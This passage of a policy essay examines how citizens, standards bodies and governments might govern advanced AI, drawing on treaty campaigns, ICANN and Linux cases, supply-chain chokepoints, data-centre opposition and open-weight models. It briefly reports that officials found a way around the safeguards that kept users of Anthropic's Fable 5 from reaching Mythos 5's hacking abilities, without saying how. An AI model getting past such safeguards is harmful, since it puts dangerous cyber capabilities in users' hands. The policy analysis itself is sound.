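The friendly states could leave Geneva and write a treaty by themselves, as Canada did with landmines. Austria hosted a conference in Vienna in April 2024 that looked like a step in that direction. The argument against such a treaty is that, without the main military powers, it would resemble the nuclear ban. It would also be harder to monitor than the mine ban. A researcher can pick up a mine and identify it, but the same drone may fly under a human pilot one day and choose its own target the next, after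 a software change. Campaigners have also had trouble with the first step of the method, because they can rarely show that a machine's decision killed a particular person.

### When an AI treaty becomes possible

The wider campaign for a treaty on AI itself has the same difficulty, since the worst harms it warns about have not happened. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, thinks this makes preventive agreement close to impossible. His *The Early Death of International AI Governance* starts from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The victors of the First World War kept building battleships for years after the war, although everyone could see the cost and the arguments for restraint were available throughout. They stopped when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships.

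Leicht finds no comparable shift on AI. The United States can regulate its own companies without anybody's permission, so it would gain little from a treaty. Checking compliance would mean giving outsiders access to model weights and training runs, which both Washington and Beijing guard closely. Other governments have little to bargain with. Negotiation also moves more slowly than the technology. Leicht's example is the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law about a minor issue and nearly failed when AI became important halfway through the process.

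So he wants campaigners to prepare for something going wrong, such as a serious misuse of AI or an arms race that has become too expensive. Leaders would then meet in a hurry and need short, narrow proposals, drafted in advance, that they could adopt in part. He warns that rushed agreements can be terrible, as at Versailles in 1919. His most hopeful model, the 2015 deal to limit Iran's nuclear programme, did not last.

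The 1922 case is a little more complicated than he suggests. Senator William Borah and American peace groups had campaigned for naval cuts since late 1920, and the government called the conference partly in response. But the campaign succeeded when the money was running out, which fits his main point. Battleships were also easy to count. The treaty ended in 1936, after Japan gave notice of withdrawal.

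Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues at Chatham House, a London research institute, share Leicht's diagnosis. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), they argue that a crisis could make governments and companies accept what they now refuse, because doing nothing would be worse. They cite the Chernobyl disaster, which led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to stricter rules for banks. They take the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning that a crisis does not guarantee cooperation.

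They ask for much more preparation than Leicht does. Besides ready-made treaty texts with agreed red lines, they want governments to give AI safety institutes formal emergency powers, invest in tools for shutting models down, and set up direct lines of communication between rivals. In their case studies, crisis governance worked best where institutions and monitoring already existed.

The response to Chernobyl supports their view. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by late September governments had opened two conventions for signature, one on early warning of accidents and one on emergency help. They could move that fast because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already drawn up guidelines on both subjects and because the conventions required little of states. Governments did not adopt a binding convention on reactor safety until 1994.

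If campaigners wait for a crisis, people may die in it. After some crises, such as an engineered pandemic or a system that nobody can switch off, there might be no good chance to negotiate. Governments banned blinding lasers before a crisis, but they did not much want those weapons. AI is closer to nuclear weapons in how much governments want it. A narrow prohibition, such as one on AI control of nuclear launches, might require the major powers to give up so little that it is possible now.

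The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to act before a crisis by reaching an international agreement, by the end of 2026, on things that AI must never do or that nobody may do with it. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced the call at the UN in September 2025, with more than 200 prominent supporters. CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, an interview with Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO, lists possible red lines, including AI in nuclear command, mass surveillance, systems that improve themselves without human authorisation, and systems that people cannot immediately switch off. PauseAI, a protest movement, wants a treaty that goes further and halts the training of the most powerful models.

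Wang also described a plan in which governments would endorse first proposals at the AI summit in India in early 2026, discuss them at a UN dialogue in Geneva, and end the year with a resolution or ministerial statement to launch treaty negotiations. Meeting the deadline would therefore have required only an agreement to start negotiating. In a paper published in March, half a year after the launch, Wilkinson and colleagues found that no international institution had made substantial progress on governing AI globally. Most existing efforts, they wrote, went no further than transparency, classifying risks or voluntary restraint.

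The call copied the landmine campaign's use of a deadline but not the other parts of that campaign. When Axworthy set his date, 50 governments had already declared support for a ban and Austria was working on a text. Ressa had famous signatories, but the call left the definitive list of prohibitions to scientists and diplomats. That made it easier to sign, but a leader who wanted to adopt red lines at a crisis meeting would not find a finished treaty in it.

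A campaign that wants a treaty text ready would have to write it and find a few governments willing to present it. Finland is one possible sponsor because it has been pushing for global control of AI, but Zaghloul questions how that push fits with its leaving the mine ban. A rival asked to give up a valuable AI system could similarly ask whether any government would keep its promise the next time it felt threatened.

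## Technical bodies that run the internet and open standards

Internet standards are the strongest evidence that non-state bodies can govern a strategic technology. Unlike treaty campaigners, the engineers who write these standards seldom ask governments to sign anything. Yet the standards are used in nearly every country, including countries at war with each other, and armies, banks and power grids depend on them.

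### Who makes the rules, and why others follow them

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes standards that let machines from different makers exchange data, such as the rules for cutting a message into packets. It has no formal membership. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list and propose text, and people take part as individuals even when an employer pays for their time. Groups decide by "rough consensus", meaning the chair judges whether the group has properly answered every serious objection, even if the objectors are still unhappy. At meetings, a chair may gauge opinion by asking people to hum for or against an idea instead of counting votes.

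IETF standards are voluntary, and some spread slowly. In the 1990s the IETF published a new internet address system, IPv6, because the old one, IPv4, was going to run out of addresses. Network operators found ways to share IPv4 addresses among many machines, and by 2026 only about half of Google's users were connecting over IPv6.

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, makes sure that no two parts of the internet use the same name or number. An ICANN subsidiary keeps track of domain names, the numerical addresses of machines, and the codes that internet protocols use (USTTI, 2023). The most sensitive record is the root zone, which lists who runs each ending, such as .com or .fr. Committees of companies, engineers and internet users write ICANN's policies, with governments as advisers. ICANN enforces them by contract, so a company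 that breaks the terms can lose the right to sell domain names.

Others follow the technical bodies' rules because leaving the shared network would harm them more than obeying. A country could set up its own root zone, but its names might clash with everyone else's, and its firms would become harder to reach from abroad. Governments also give up very little by obeying. China, for example, blocks a great many foreign websites while using the same system of names and numbers as everyone else.

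The IETF has more trouble when a government wants a feature that its standards leave out. In 2000 it announced that it would not build wiretapping into its standards, although American law required telephone companies to make their networks tappable. Cisco and other equipment makers then designed interception features themselves.

### Postel's root servers

In January 1998, before ICANN existed, an American company called Network Solutions kept the master copy of the root zone under a government contract, and other root servers around the world copied it. Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, assigned the internet's names and numbers under a contract with the Defense Department, according to Tech Monitor. He had been doing so since long before Network Solutions got its contract.

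That month Postel emailed the operators of other root servers and asked them to copy the list from his machine instead. They agreed. Postel later counted five servers, but according to an account on ScienceGate, he wrote to eight of the twelve operators, all personally loyal to him. Users noticed nothing, because his machine supplied the same data.

According to *Jon Postel's papers*, a message on an internet history mailing list, one of the operators Postel approached, probably the US Army, alerted Network Solutions. The company complained to Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's adviser on the internet. Magaziner telephoned Postel and the university's lawyers, and Postel reversed the change. *History of unannounced changes to the DNS core* (Donelan, 2003) collects press reports from that week, in which Becky Burr, a Commerce Department official, said the government was "very concerned".

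Postel called his redirection of the DNS root a test. Simon (2002), in *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?*, wrote that Postel was trying to put the root where he sincerely thought it belonged, and that this was neither a test nor a hijacking. Another message in the same thread cites a taped interview in which Magaziner recalled Postel suggesting the word "test" to save face. *DNS root redirection test* presents the opposing view that Network Solutions might have broken away and Postel was sensibly testing a way around it.

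Whatever Postel intended, he controlled much of the root for about a week because its operators trusted him, and one angry call from the White House ended it. He worked for an American university on Pentagon funding, so he was in a weak position to refuse. ICANN took over his work later that year, and the Commerce Department kept the right to approve every change to the root zone.

### The end of the American contract

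Other governments resented that right, especially after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013. In March 2014 the Commerce Department said it would give up its role, provided that no government or intergovernmental body took its place. ICANN's committees spent two years working out how to hold its board to account without the department.

Some members of Congress tried to stop the handover. In March 2016 senators wrote to ICANN's board about its dealings with China. CircleID's *Senate Letter to ICANN Board Showcases Critical Misunderstanding of What ICANN Is* (2016) argued that the senators were wrong to assume ICANN should avoid doing business with a country because it censors speech. Four American states sued, but a federal judge refused to intervene, and the contract ended on 1 October 2016.

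The root zone has worked without a supervising government since the United States gave up that role, which is good evidence that ICANN does not need one for its daily work. But Drezner would point out that the United States did so by choice, and Postel's earlier attempt to take control without permission had failed. ICANN is still incorporated in California, and has had to get licences from the US Treasury to serve some customers in countries under sanctions.

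### Ukraine's request

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domain endings, help revoke the certificates that prove a Russian website is genuine, and shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg (Digital Watch, *Ukraine asks ICANN to cut Russia off from the domain space*). Ukraine also asked RIPE NCC, the body that hands out internet addresses in Europe, to withdraw the addresses of its Russian members.

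Both refused. According to Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask*, ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, wrote that it had "no sanction-levying authority" and that acting against one country at another's request would permanently damage trust in the system. He also explained that ICANN could not carry out much of the request, because other organisations issue the certificates and independent operators run the root servers.

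Marby was making the Red Cross's argument that a body serving all sides cannot punish one of them. But Murphy (2022) reports that 36 technology policy veterans, including current and former ICANN directors, proposed a list of sanctioned domains and addresses that could be blocked in a crisis. Several companies that sell domain names, including Namecheap and GoDaddy, announced their own boycotts.

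ICANN could refuse Ukraine's request fairly safely, because Ukraine had no power over it and Washington was not making the same request. RIPE NCC, based in Amsterdam, had less freedom where European sanctions applied. It froze the registrations of sanctioned members, who kept their addresses but could not transfer them or get more.

### Linux and the sanctions list

American sanctions law had a greater effect on Linux. The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system that runs most web servers and all Android phones. Thousands of people write it, and maintainers decide which changes go into each part. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, the project's second-in-command, removed twelve maintainers from the official list. heise online's *Linux* quotes his only explanation, "various compliance requirements". Some of the twelve had email addresses at Russian companies, including a subsidiary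 of the state-owned Sberbank. A few days later Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, confirmed that sanctions were the reason, according to The Insider's *I’m Finnish. Did you think I'd be supporting Russian aggression?*.

James Bottomley, another maintainer, then published the lawyers' advice, which It's FOSS reprinted. The advice was that nobody could be a listed maintainer if their employer, or a company that owned it, was under American sanctions. In *On Linux MAINTAINERS file removal of Russian developers*, laforge (2024) complained that the project had given no proper explanation and had published a paragraph of advice instead of a legal analysis.

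The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025) explains that a developer can break the sanctions without knowing it. Accepting an unsolicited correction from a sanctioned firm's employee is probably legal, but discussing with that employee how to improve it might count as providing a service. The Treasury had not said how its rules applied to open-source work, so the lawyers had to guess, and developers who guessed wrong could face large fines or prosecution. This risk was enough to make the project comply without a court order.

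The sanctions changed who could help run the Linux project, but Russian companies can still copy and modify the kernel because its licence lets anyone do so.

### RISC-V moves to Switzerland

The organisation behind RISC-V, a standard for computer chips, tried to get beyond the US government's reach before it faced any restrictions. RISC-V is an instruction set, the list of basic commands through which software controls a processor. Chip designers usually pay to license one from Arm or Intel, but RISC-V, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010, is free. In 2019, with the United States restricting trade with the Chinese company Huawei, foreign members feared that they would be restricted next. The foundation's chief executive, Calista Redmond, told Reuters, in a story carried by the South China Morning Post, that it had faced no restrictions so far. The foundation moved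 from Delaware to Switzerland anyway, in March 2020, and became RISC-V International.

It has thrived there, growing from 236 members in 2019 to more than 4,600 in 2025, according to CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership*. Of its 24 premier members, 12 are Chinese and nine American. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the US government can no longer stop the organisation from publishing standards or admitting Chinese firms. The government can only restrict what Americans do.

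Some American lawmakers want to use that power. In 2023 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with China, proposed requiring Americans to get an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V. One person quoted by TechCentral replied, "It would be like banning us from working on the internet." That November Gallagher and 17 colleagues wrote to the Commerce Department, describing Western dominance of chip design as a chokepoint that the United States had already used against China. They proposed that the country develop RISC-V only with its allies (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on Safeguarding American Chip Design*, 2023). In April 2024 the department said that it was reviewing the risks but would be careful not to harm American companies.

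Senator Mark Warner tried again in September 2025, complaining that Chinese firms held nearly half the seats on RISC-V's board and that some, including Huawei, were on the American trade blacklist (Warner, 2025). He asked the department to consider export controls on American contributions to any project that such firms help to govern. He also said that the PyTorch Foundation, which looks after some of the most widely used software for building AI models, had Chinese members.

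CSET and CSIS both think that forcing American firms out of RISC-V would hurt the United States more than China, because the work would continue without them. Something similar happened in 2019, when the controls on Huawei drove American companies out of important telecoms standards bodies and the government had to write an exemption to let them back in. American chip companies also have a lot invested in RISC-V, and Nvidia expected to ship about a billion RISC-V cores in 2024. In July 2026 Qi Xiaoning, an Alibaba vice-president, said that Chinese, American and European companies were still working as "one unified ecosystem" (Shen, 2026, *World working together 'as one ecosystem' on RISC-V chip research*). Alibaba benefits from that arrangement, which nobody has broken up so far.

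RISC-V International is hard to shut down partly because it controls little. Anyone may use its standard for any purpose, so it could not stop a company from building a dangerous chip even if every member wanted it to.

### Coordination and restraint

Internet standards mostly solve problems of coordination, where everyone gains if all follow the same rule, as when drivers keep to one side of the road. Arms limits and research halts involve problems of restraint, where each side gains by breaking the rule while the others keep it. The table gives one side's score in two invented games in which both sides face the same choice.

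| One side's choice | The other keeps the rule | The other breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination: keep the rule | 3 | 0 |
| Coordination: break it | 0 | 1 |
| Restraint: keep the rule | 3 | 0 |
| Restraint: break it | 4 | 1 |

The games differ in only one score. Suppose two networks use the same new standard. If one drops it, that network can no longer reach the other and its score falls from 3 to 0, so it has no reason to leave and nobody has to enforce the standard. If both networks are still on an old standard, they score 1 each and neither gains by switching alone, which is roughly what has held back the new address system.

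Two companies might agree not to build a dangerous but profitable system. If both keep the agreement, each scores 3. If only one breaks it, that company has the market to itself and scores 4, while its rival scores 0. If both break it, each scores 1. Each company does better by breaking the agreement whatever its rival does, so both end up with 1 instead of 3. Cooperation is harder here than in the strike against war in 1914, when a party that was sure the other would strike would have had no reason to cheat.

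A large enough penalty can fix this. Breaking the rule gains one point in either column, so the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty must exceed one point. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty must be more than 2 points, and if they catch one in ten, more than 10. Rivals who face the same choice year after year may also hold back for fear of losing each other's cooperation, but only if each can see what the other did and a single breach does not give a lasting lead.

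### Which parts of AI governance are which

Connecting AI systems to other software is a coordination problem. In November 2024 Anthropic published a common method for this, the Model Context Protocol. OpenAI and Google adopted it within months, although they compete with Anthropic. In December 2025 Anthropic transferred it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation. Shared formats for reporting accidents should spread as easily, though companies may be less keen to fill them in.

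Choosing not to train a powerful model, delaying its release for safety tests and withholding a dangerous ability all require restraint. Some problems are partly about restraint and partly about coordination. A standard label for AI-generated pictures helps honest publishers, but forgers gain by leaving it off. Developers benefit from shared safety tests, but each also gains by training its model specifically to pass them.

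The people who run a shared network can sometimes limit how it is used. Web browsers accept a site's certificate only if it comes from an issuer that the browser's maker trusts. In 2019 Kazakhstan's government told its citizens to install a certificate that would let it read their encrypted traffic. Google, Apple and Mozilla changed their browsers to reject it, and they blocked a second attempt in December 2020. They exercised all four powers, since they set a rule, detected a breach, made the certificate useless and held out against a government. But Kazakhstan is not a great power, and Google and Apple are companies, not a citizens' movement.

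Bayer, in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, suggests a similar system for AI. Many customers reach the most capable models through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. Bayer would have a new international organisation license these APIs and list them under a dedicated domain ending, .aiapi, created with ICANN. A developer that broke the organisation's safety principles would lose its licence and its listing.

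ICANN already allows domain endings with entry rules, such as .bank, so it would not have to punish developers itself. But losing such an address would do a developer very little harm, since it could offer the same model from a .com address the next day. Bayer accepts that developers could use unregistered connections or run a model privately, and open-weight models need no connection to the developer. The penalty would matter only if cloud providers, large customers or governments refused to deal with unlicensed developers, and they would then be the ones enforcing the rule.

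## The inputs to advanced AI and who can cut them off

Bayer's licensing scheme would need cloud providers to turn away unlicensed developers, and there are few large providers to persuade. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, so the companies that supply it could shut them down. But those companies earn billions from the rent, and some own shares in the developers they supply.

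Frontier systems need other inputs besides compute. The times in this table are rough guesses at how long a developer would take to replace each input if its current holders withdrew it.

| Input | Who controls it | Who outside government could withhold it | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | ASML, a Dutch company, for the most advanced kind | ASML's managers and engineers | Ten years or more |
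| Chips | Nvidia and a few other designers, TSMC in Taiwan, three memory makers | The firms and their factory workers | Three to five years |
| Data centres and power | Mostly the five American companies | Residents, landowners, building workers | One to three years, at another site |
| Skilled staff | The staff themselves | Researchers and engineers | Months for most, longer for a whole team |
| Trained weights | The developer, until it releases them | The developer, before release only | Months, for a close rival to catch up |

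### Workers at the chip makers

ASML is the only company that sells machines for printing the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Each one costs well over $100 million, and ASML took about two decades to bring the technology from research into factories. Chinese engineers have built a prototype, but by late 2025 they had not made working chips with it. TSMC uses ASML's machines to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the special fast memory those chips need. Memory now accounts for 63 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

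A few hundred thousand people work for these companies, and far fewer do jobs that nobody else could take over. The general strike of 1914 would have needed millions. In theory, these workers are better placed to refuse their labour than any before them.

TSMC's workers in Taiwan have no union, and its founder, Morris Chang, has given that as one reason for its success. Samsung's workers have unions, and in July 2024 they held the first strike in the company's history, seeking better pay and bonuses and an extra day of leave. The union said about 6,500 people took part. They went back to work in August without an agreement. Samsung reported no loss of production. Modern chip factories are highly automated, and the company had enough non-striking staff to keep them running.

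SK Hynix's union did much better in September 2025, when the company agreed to share 10 per cent of its operating profit with staff and removed the cap on bonuses. The deal is good for the workers, but it gives them a direct interest in selling more AI memory, whereas a German munitions worker in 1914 got his ordinary wage whether or not there was a war.

Nothing suggests that any of these unions wants a say in how the chips are used. A union that did would quickly come into conflict with its government. South Korea's labour minister can suspend a strike for 30 days if it threatens the national economy. In Taiwan, many people believe that the world's need for TSMC's chips helps protect the island from China. Unlike the British dockers who refused a cargo in 1920, many workers there would therefore see a refusal to make the chips as disarming their own country.

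### How governments use the same chokepoints

Governments have found it much easier to interrupt the supply. In October 2022 the United States stopped sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and many tools for making them, and its rules also cover goods made abroad with American technology. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and in January 2024 it partly revoked a licence for some older models. ASML wanted those sales and its managers criticised the restrictions, but it complied.

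Washington can also relax the rules. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. The people who design and manufacture the chips made neither decision.

Smugglers evade the controls even though customs officers and prosecutors enforce them. Forlini (2026) reports in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Taiwan detained an Nvidia employee in July 2026 on suspicion of helping to smuggle AI servers to China. The controls have also given China a strong reason to build its own industry, and Huawei now makes AI chips in large numbers. Smugglers could evade a citizens' coalition's embargo in the same way, and the coalition would have no power to arrest them.

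### Residents against data centres

People who live near a proposed data centre have had far more success than chip workers, because a developer needs a site and usually a local council's permission to build on it. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. The same tracker counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the next quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

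Cancellations are a stricter test than delays, because a delayed project may still go ahead. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) cites another tracker, Relae, which found that community opposition ended 16 projects worth about $64 billion in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and stopped four more with zoning bans. The developers of the other five withdrew.

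These sums are large even for this industry. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, so $64 billion would buy about 1.7 gigawatts of capacity if the cancelled budgets included the chips. OpenAI's entire computing fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

Some governments have temporarily stopped considering data centre projects. In April 2026 Maine's legislature became the first to approve a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. That summer New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused environmental permits for the largest data centres for up to a year, with 39 applications waiting, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. By August more than 100 local governments had passed bans or restrictions, and Texas had halted new grid connections for data centres until it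 finished an audit (McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026)).

Some councils paused data centre construction before anyone had asked to build there. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists Independence County, Arkansas, which imposed a moratorium until 2031 over concerns about its water supply. The city of Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year pause after Google proposed a $2 billion centre across the state line in Minnesota.

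On 3 November 2026, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The measures they passed included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoria. Voters also rejected 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centres. A Gallup poll in May 2026 found that nearly three-quarters of Americans, including more than 60 per cent of Republicans, opposed having a data centre built in their area.

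Local opposition to data centres is the clearest case of citizens withholding something that AI companies need, but it has barely slowed the companies so far. Construction in the main American markets reached a record in the first half of 2026, and Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia as the busiest place to build (Vincent 2026, *CBRE*). Vincent does list local approval, along with power and fibre connections, as a limit on growth. Most local moratoria are pauses while officials write rules (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*), and a developer can often wait or go elsewhere. New York's pause covers a small market. The New York and New Jersey area had 657 megawatts of data centres running at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 in Virginia.

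The opponents mostly object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise and pollution. That helps them win, because these harms are near and easy to show, like those Keck and Sikkink found in successful campaigns. But a company that paid for its own power station and recycled its water could satisfy many of them without changing the AI inside. Organised labour is also divided. Mark McManus, who leads the American plumbers' and pipefitters' union, said New York's moratorium "kills good-paying union jobs".

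American counties and cities get their zoning powers from their states, and a state that wanted the investment could take those powers back. Local groups outside the United States have stopped projects too. Meta gave up plans for a huge data centre at Zeewolde in the Netherlands in 2022 after residents and then the Dutch Senate objected, and Google started over on its plans for a site in Santiago, Chile, in 2024 after an environmental court partly revoked its permit. These groups share arguments, but no international body coordinates them, so a company turned away in one country can apply in another.

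### What it would cost to build a rival

Skilled staff can quit, and no government can easily stop them, but leaving a company does not remove their skills from the industry. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and Mira Murati, its former technology chief, both left and founded new AI companies, and Forlini reports that Nvidia has invested $5 billion in Sutskever's. Others have stayed and signed open letters. A coalition could instead build its own frontier model, set the rules for it, and offer such people jobs there.

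The most expensive training run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023 (Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*). An earlier Epoch AI study found that hardware made up 47 to 67 per cent of the cost of developing a model and staff 29 to 49 per cent, with energy taking the small remainder. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, project how the bill will grow:

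| Projected cost, $ billion | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

The training run is the smaller part of the expense, because developers first spend heavily on experiments and on models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research compute budget in 2024, and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. If the same shares applied to a $6.6 billion run in 2028, total research compute, including the run, would cost between $29 billion and $69 billion. A newcomer could skip some of the research by copying what had worked for others. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, and three companies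 are too few to settle the question.

If ten million people each paid a coalition $10 a month, it would raise $1.2 billion a year. That is about enough for one leading training run at 2026 prices, with nothing left for experiments. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing from July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI, or about $1.2 billion every eleven days.

Abecassis and colleagues want governments to share the cost instead. They estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, and argue that mid-sized countries could reach the frontier only by working together. They base this partly on the fact that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They also cite the computing facilities Europe has already promised to build, including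 five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027.

Together, those five would hold half a million chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Newer chips are each equivalent to several H100s, which would narrow the gap, but OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Abecassis and colleagues concede that matching such spending is not feasible in the short term. They hope to get close by concentrating on reliability and cheaper methods, as the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral did.

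A government-funded AI programme may work as industrial policy, and CERN and Airbus are respectable precedents. It would not put citizens in charge, because the governments that paid for it would run it. It also would not restrain anyone else, because a model's owner can set rules only for that model. The programme might speed up the race by adding another competitor.

Volunteers could in principle supply the computers. In 2020 hundreds of thousands of people lent their machines to Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, and together those machines outperformed the fastest supercomputer of the day. That worked because the simulations split into pieces that each computer can finish alone. The chips training a language model have to exchange results after every small step, and a home internet connection is thousands of times slower than the cables inside a data centre.

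Researchers have partly solved this by letting each group of chips train alone for about a hundred steps and then exchange a compressed summary. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used the method in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines from about 30 contributors across three continents. In early 2026 another project trained a 72-billion-parameter model, Covenant-72B, with participants who joined over the internet and earned cryptocurrency for their work.

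The usual rule of thumb multiplies a model's parameters by the words and word-fragments it reads in training, and then by six, to get the number of calculations:

10 billion × 1 trillion × 6 = 6 × 10²²

GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train, more than 300 times as many as INTELLECT-1, and the largest models since then have taken at least ten times as many as GPT-4. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³. Most contributors to INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B used professional servers that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so these were not really citizens' computers.

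The largest open collaboration relied on state support. In 2022, more than a thousand researchers trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on a French public supercomputer with a grant worth about €3 million. According to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, France is now working with the University of Bristol on distributed training that would let national computing centres share a training run while keeping their own data at home. Ordinary volunteers would not take part in these shared runs.

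### The order to switch off Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly it can cut off a model that runs on its developer's own service. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department not to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5, its newest public model, or to Mythos 5, the more powerful cybersecurity system underneath it. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. The company said it had no choice but to disable both models for everyone, and did so that night. Its older models stayed available.

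Officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that kept Fable 5's users from using Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the trick was narrow and would bring out similar abilities in rival models that the order did not cover. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Some critics suspected that the order was instead punishment, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

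The department lifted the order on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security flaws itself, tell officials about malicious use and help write standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions, according to a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW, the German broadcaster. Meanwhile, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request (Axios, 2026, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*).

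During the 18-day episode, the government used all four powers. It made a rule, learned of a weakness, took a product with hundreds of millions of users off the market, and was in no danger of being overruled. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process with clear rules. The order was evidence of how much power the government has over hosted models and how little notice or explanation it has to give. A citizens' coalition that wanted a model switched off would probably do better to persuade a minister than to try to switch it off itself.

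### Models that nobody can recall

The Commerce Department could do this because Fable 5 ran only on computers that Anthropic controlled. No one can cut off an open-weight model this way. Its weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own or rented machines and remove its safeguards. Even the largest of these files fits on an ordinary disk drive, and neither the developer nor its government can get the copies back.

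In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a free model that rivalled the best American ones. The Trump administration considered banning Chinese open models, partly because it feared a severe cyberattack. On 24 July Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies published an open letter against restricting open weights. By early August it had 235 signatories, including OpenAI (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, that relying on a few closed models gives a few providers control of critical technology, and that open models let many researchers find and fix weaknesses.

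Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a ban would be protectionist and ineffective, but he doubted that open weights help defenders more than attackers. He preferred tighter limits on chip exports to China, action against companies that train their models on a rival's answers, and safety tests for every powerful model, open or closed.

Forlini noticed that the companies' principles matched their business interests. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs open models, and software companies like having a cheap alternative to paying OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic sells closed models, and limits on Chinese competitors would help it. These interests are a reason not to count 235 companies as 235 independent opinions, though they don't make any of the arguments wrong.

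The dispute would also divide a citizens' coalition. Members who mainly fear that a few companies will control AI have reason to welcome open weights, which let a university, a small country or a cooperative use a strong model without anyone's permission. Others, more worried about misuse or loss of control, have reason to want the most dangerous models kept closed, because a halt that depends on a few developers won't work once thousands of people have the weights.

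Abecassis and colleagues do not think open models are enough for the first group either. Some have licences that forbid certain uses, and they expect security agencies to press developers to stop releasing weights as models become more dangerous. That pressure works on companies within a government's reach, but the US government could not stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3. It can forbid American firms to use or host the model, though a ban would mostly bind people who obey the law. In the 1990s the United States tried to stop the export of strong encryption software by classing it as a munition, and opponents printed the source code in a book and exported the book instead.

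Running a powerful model for many users still takes a lot of chips, so cloud companies could limit the use of a model they thought dangerous by refusing to host it. But an attacker who needed only a few copies could rent servers elsewhere or buy them. To keep such a model from spreading, a coalition would have to persuade its developer before release, and the developer of Kimi K3 was a company in Beijing.

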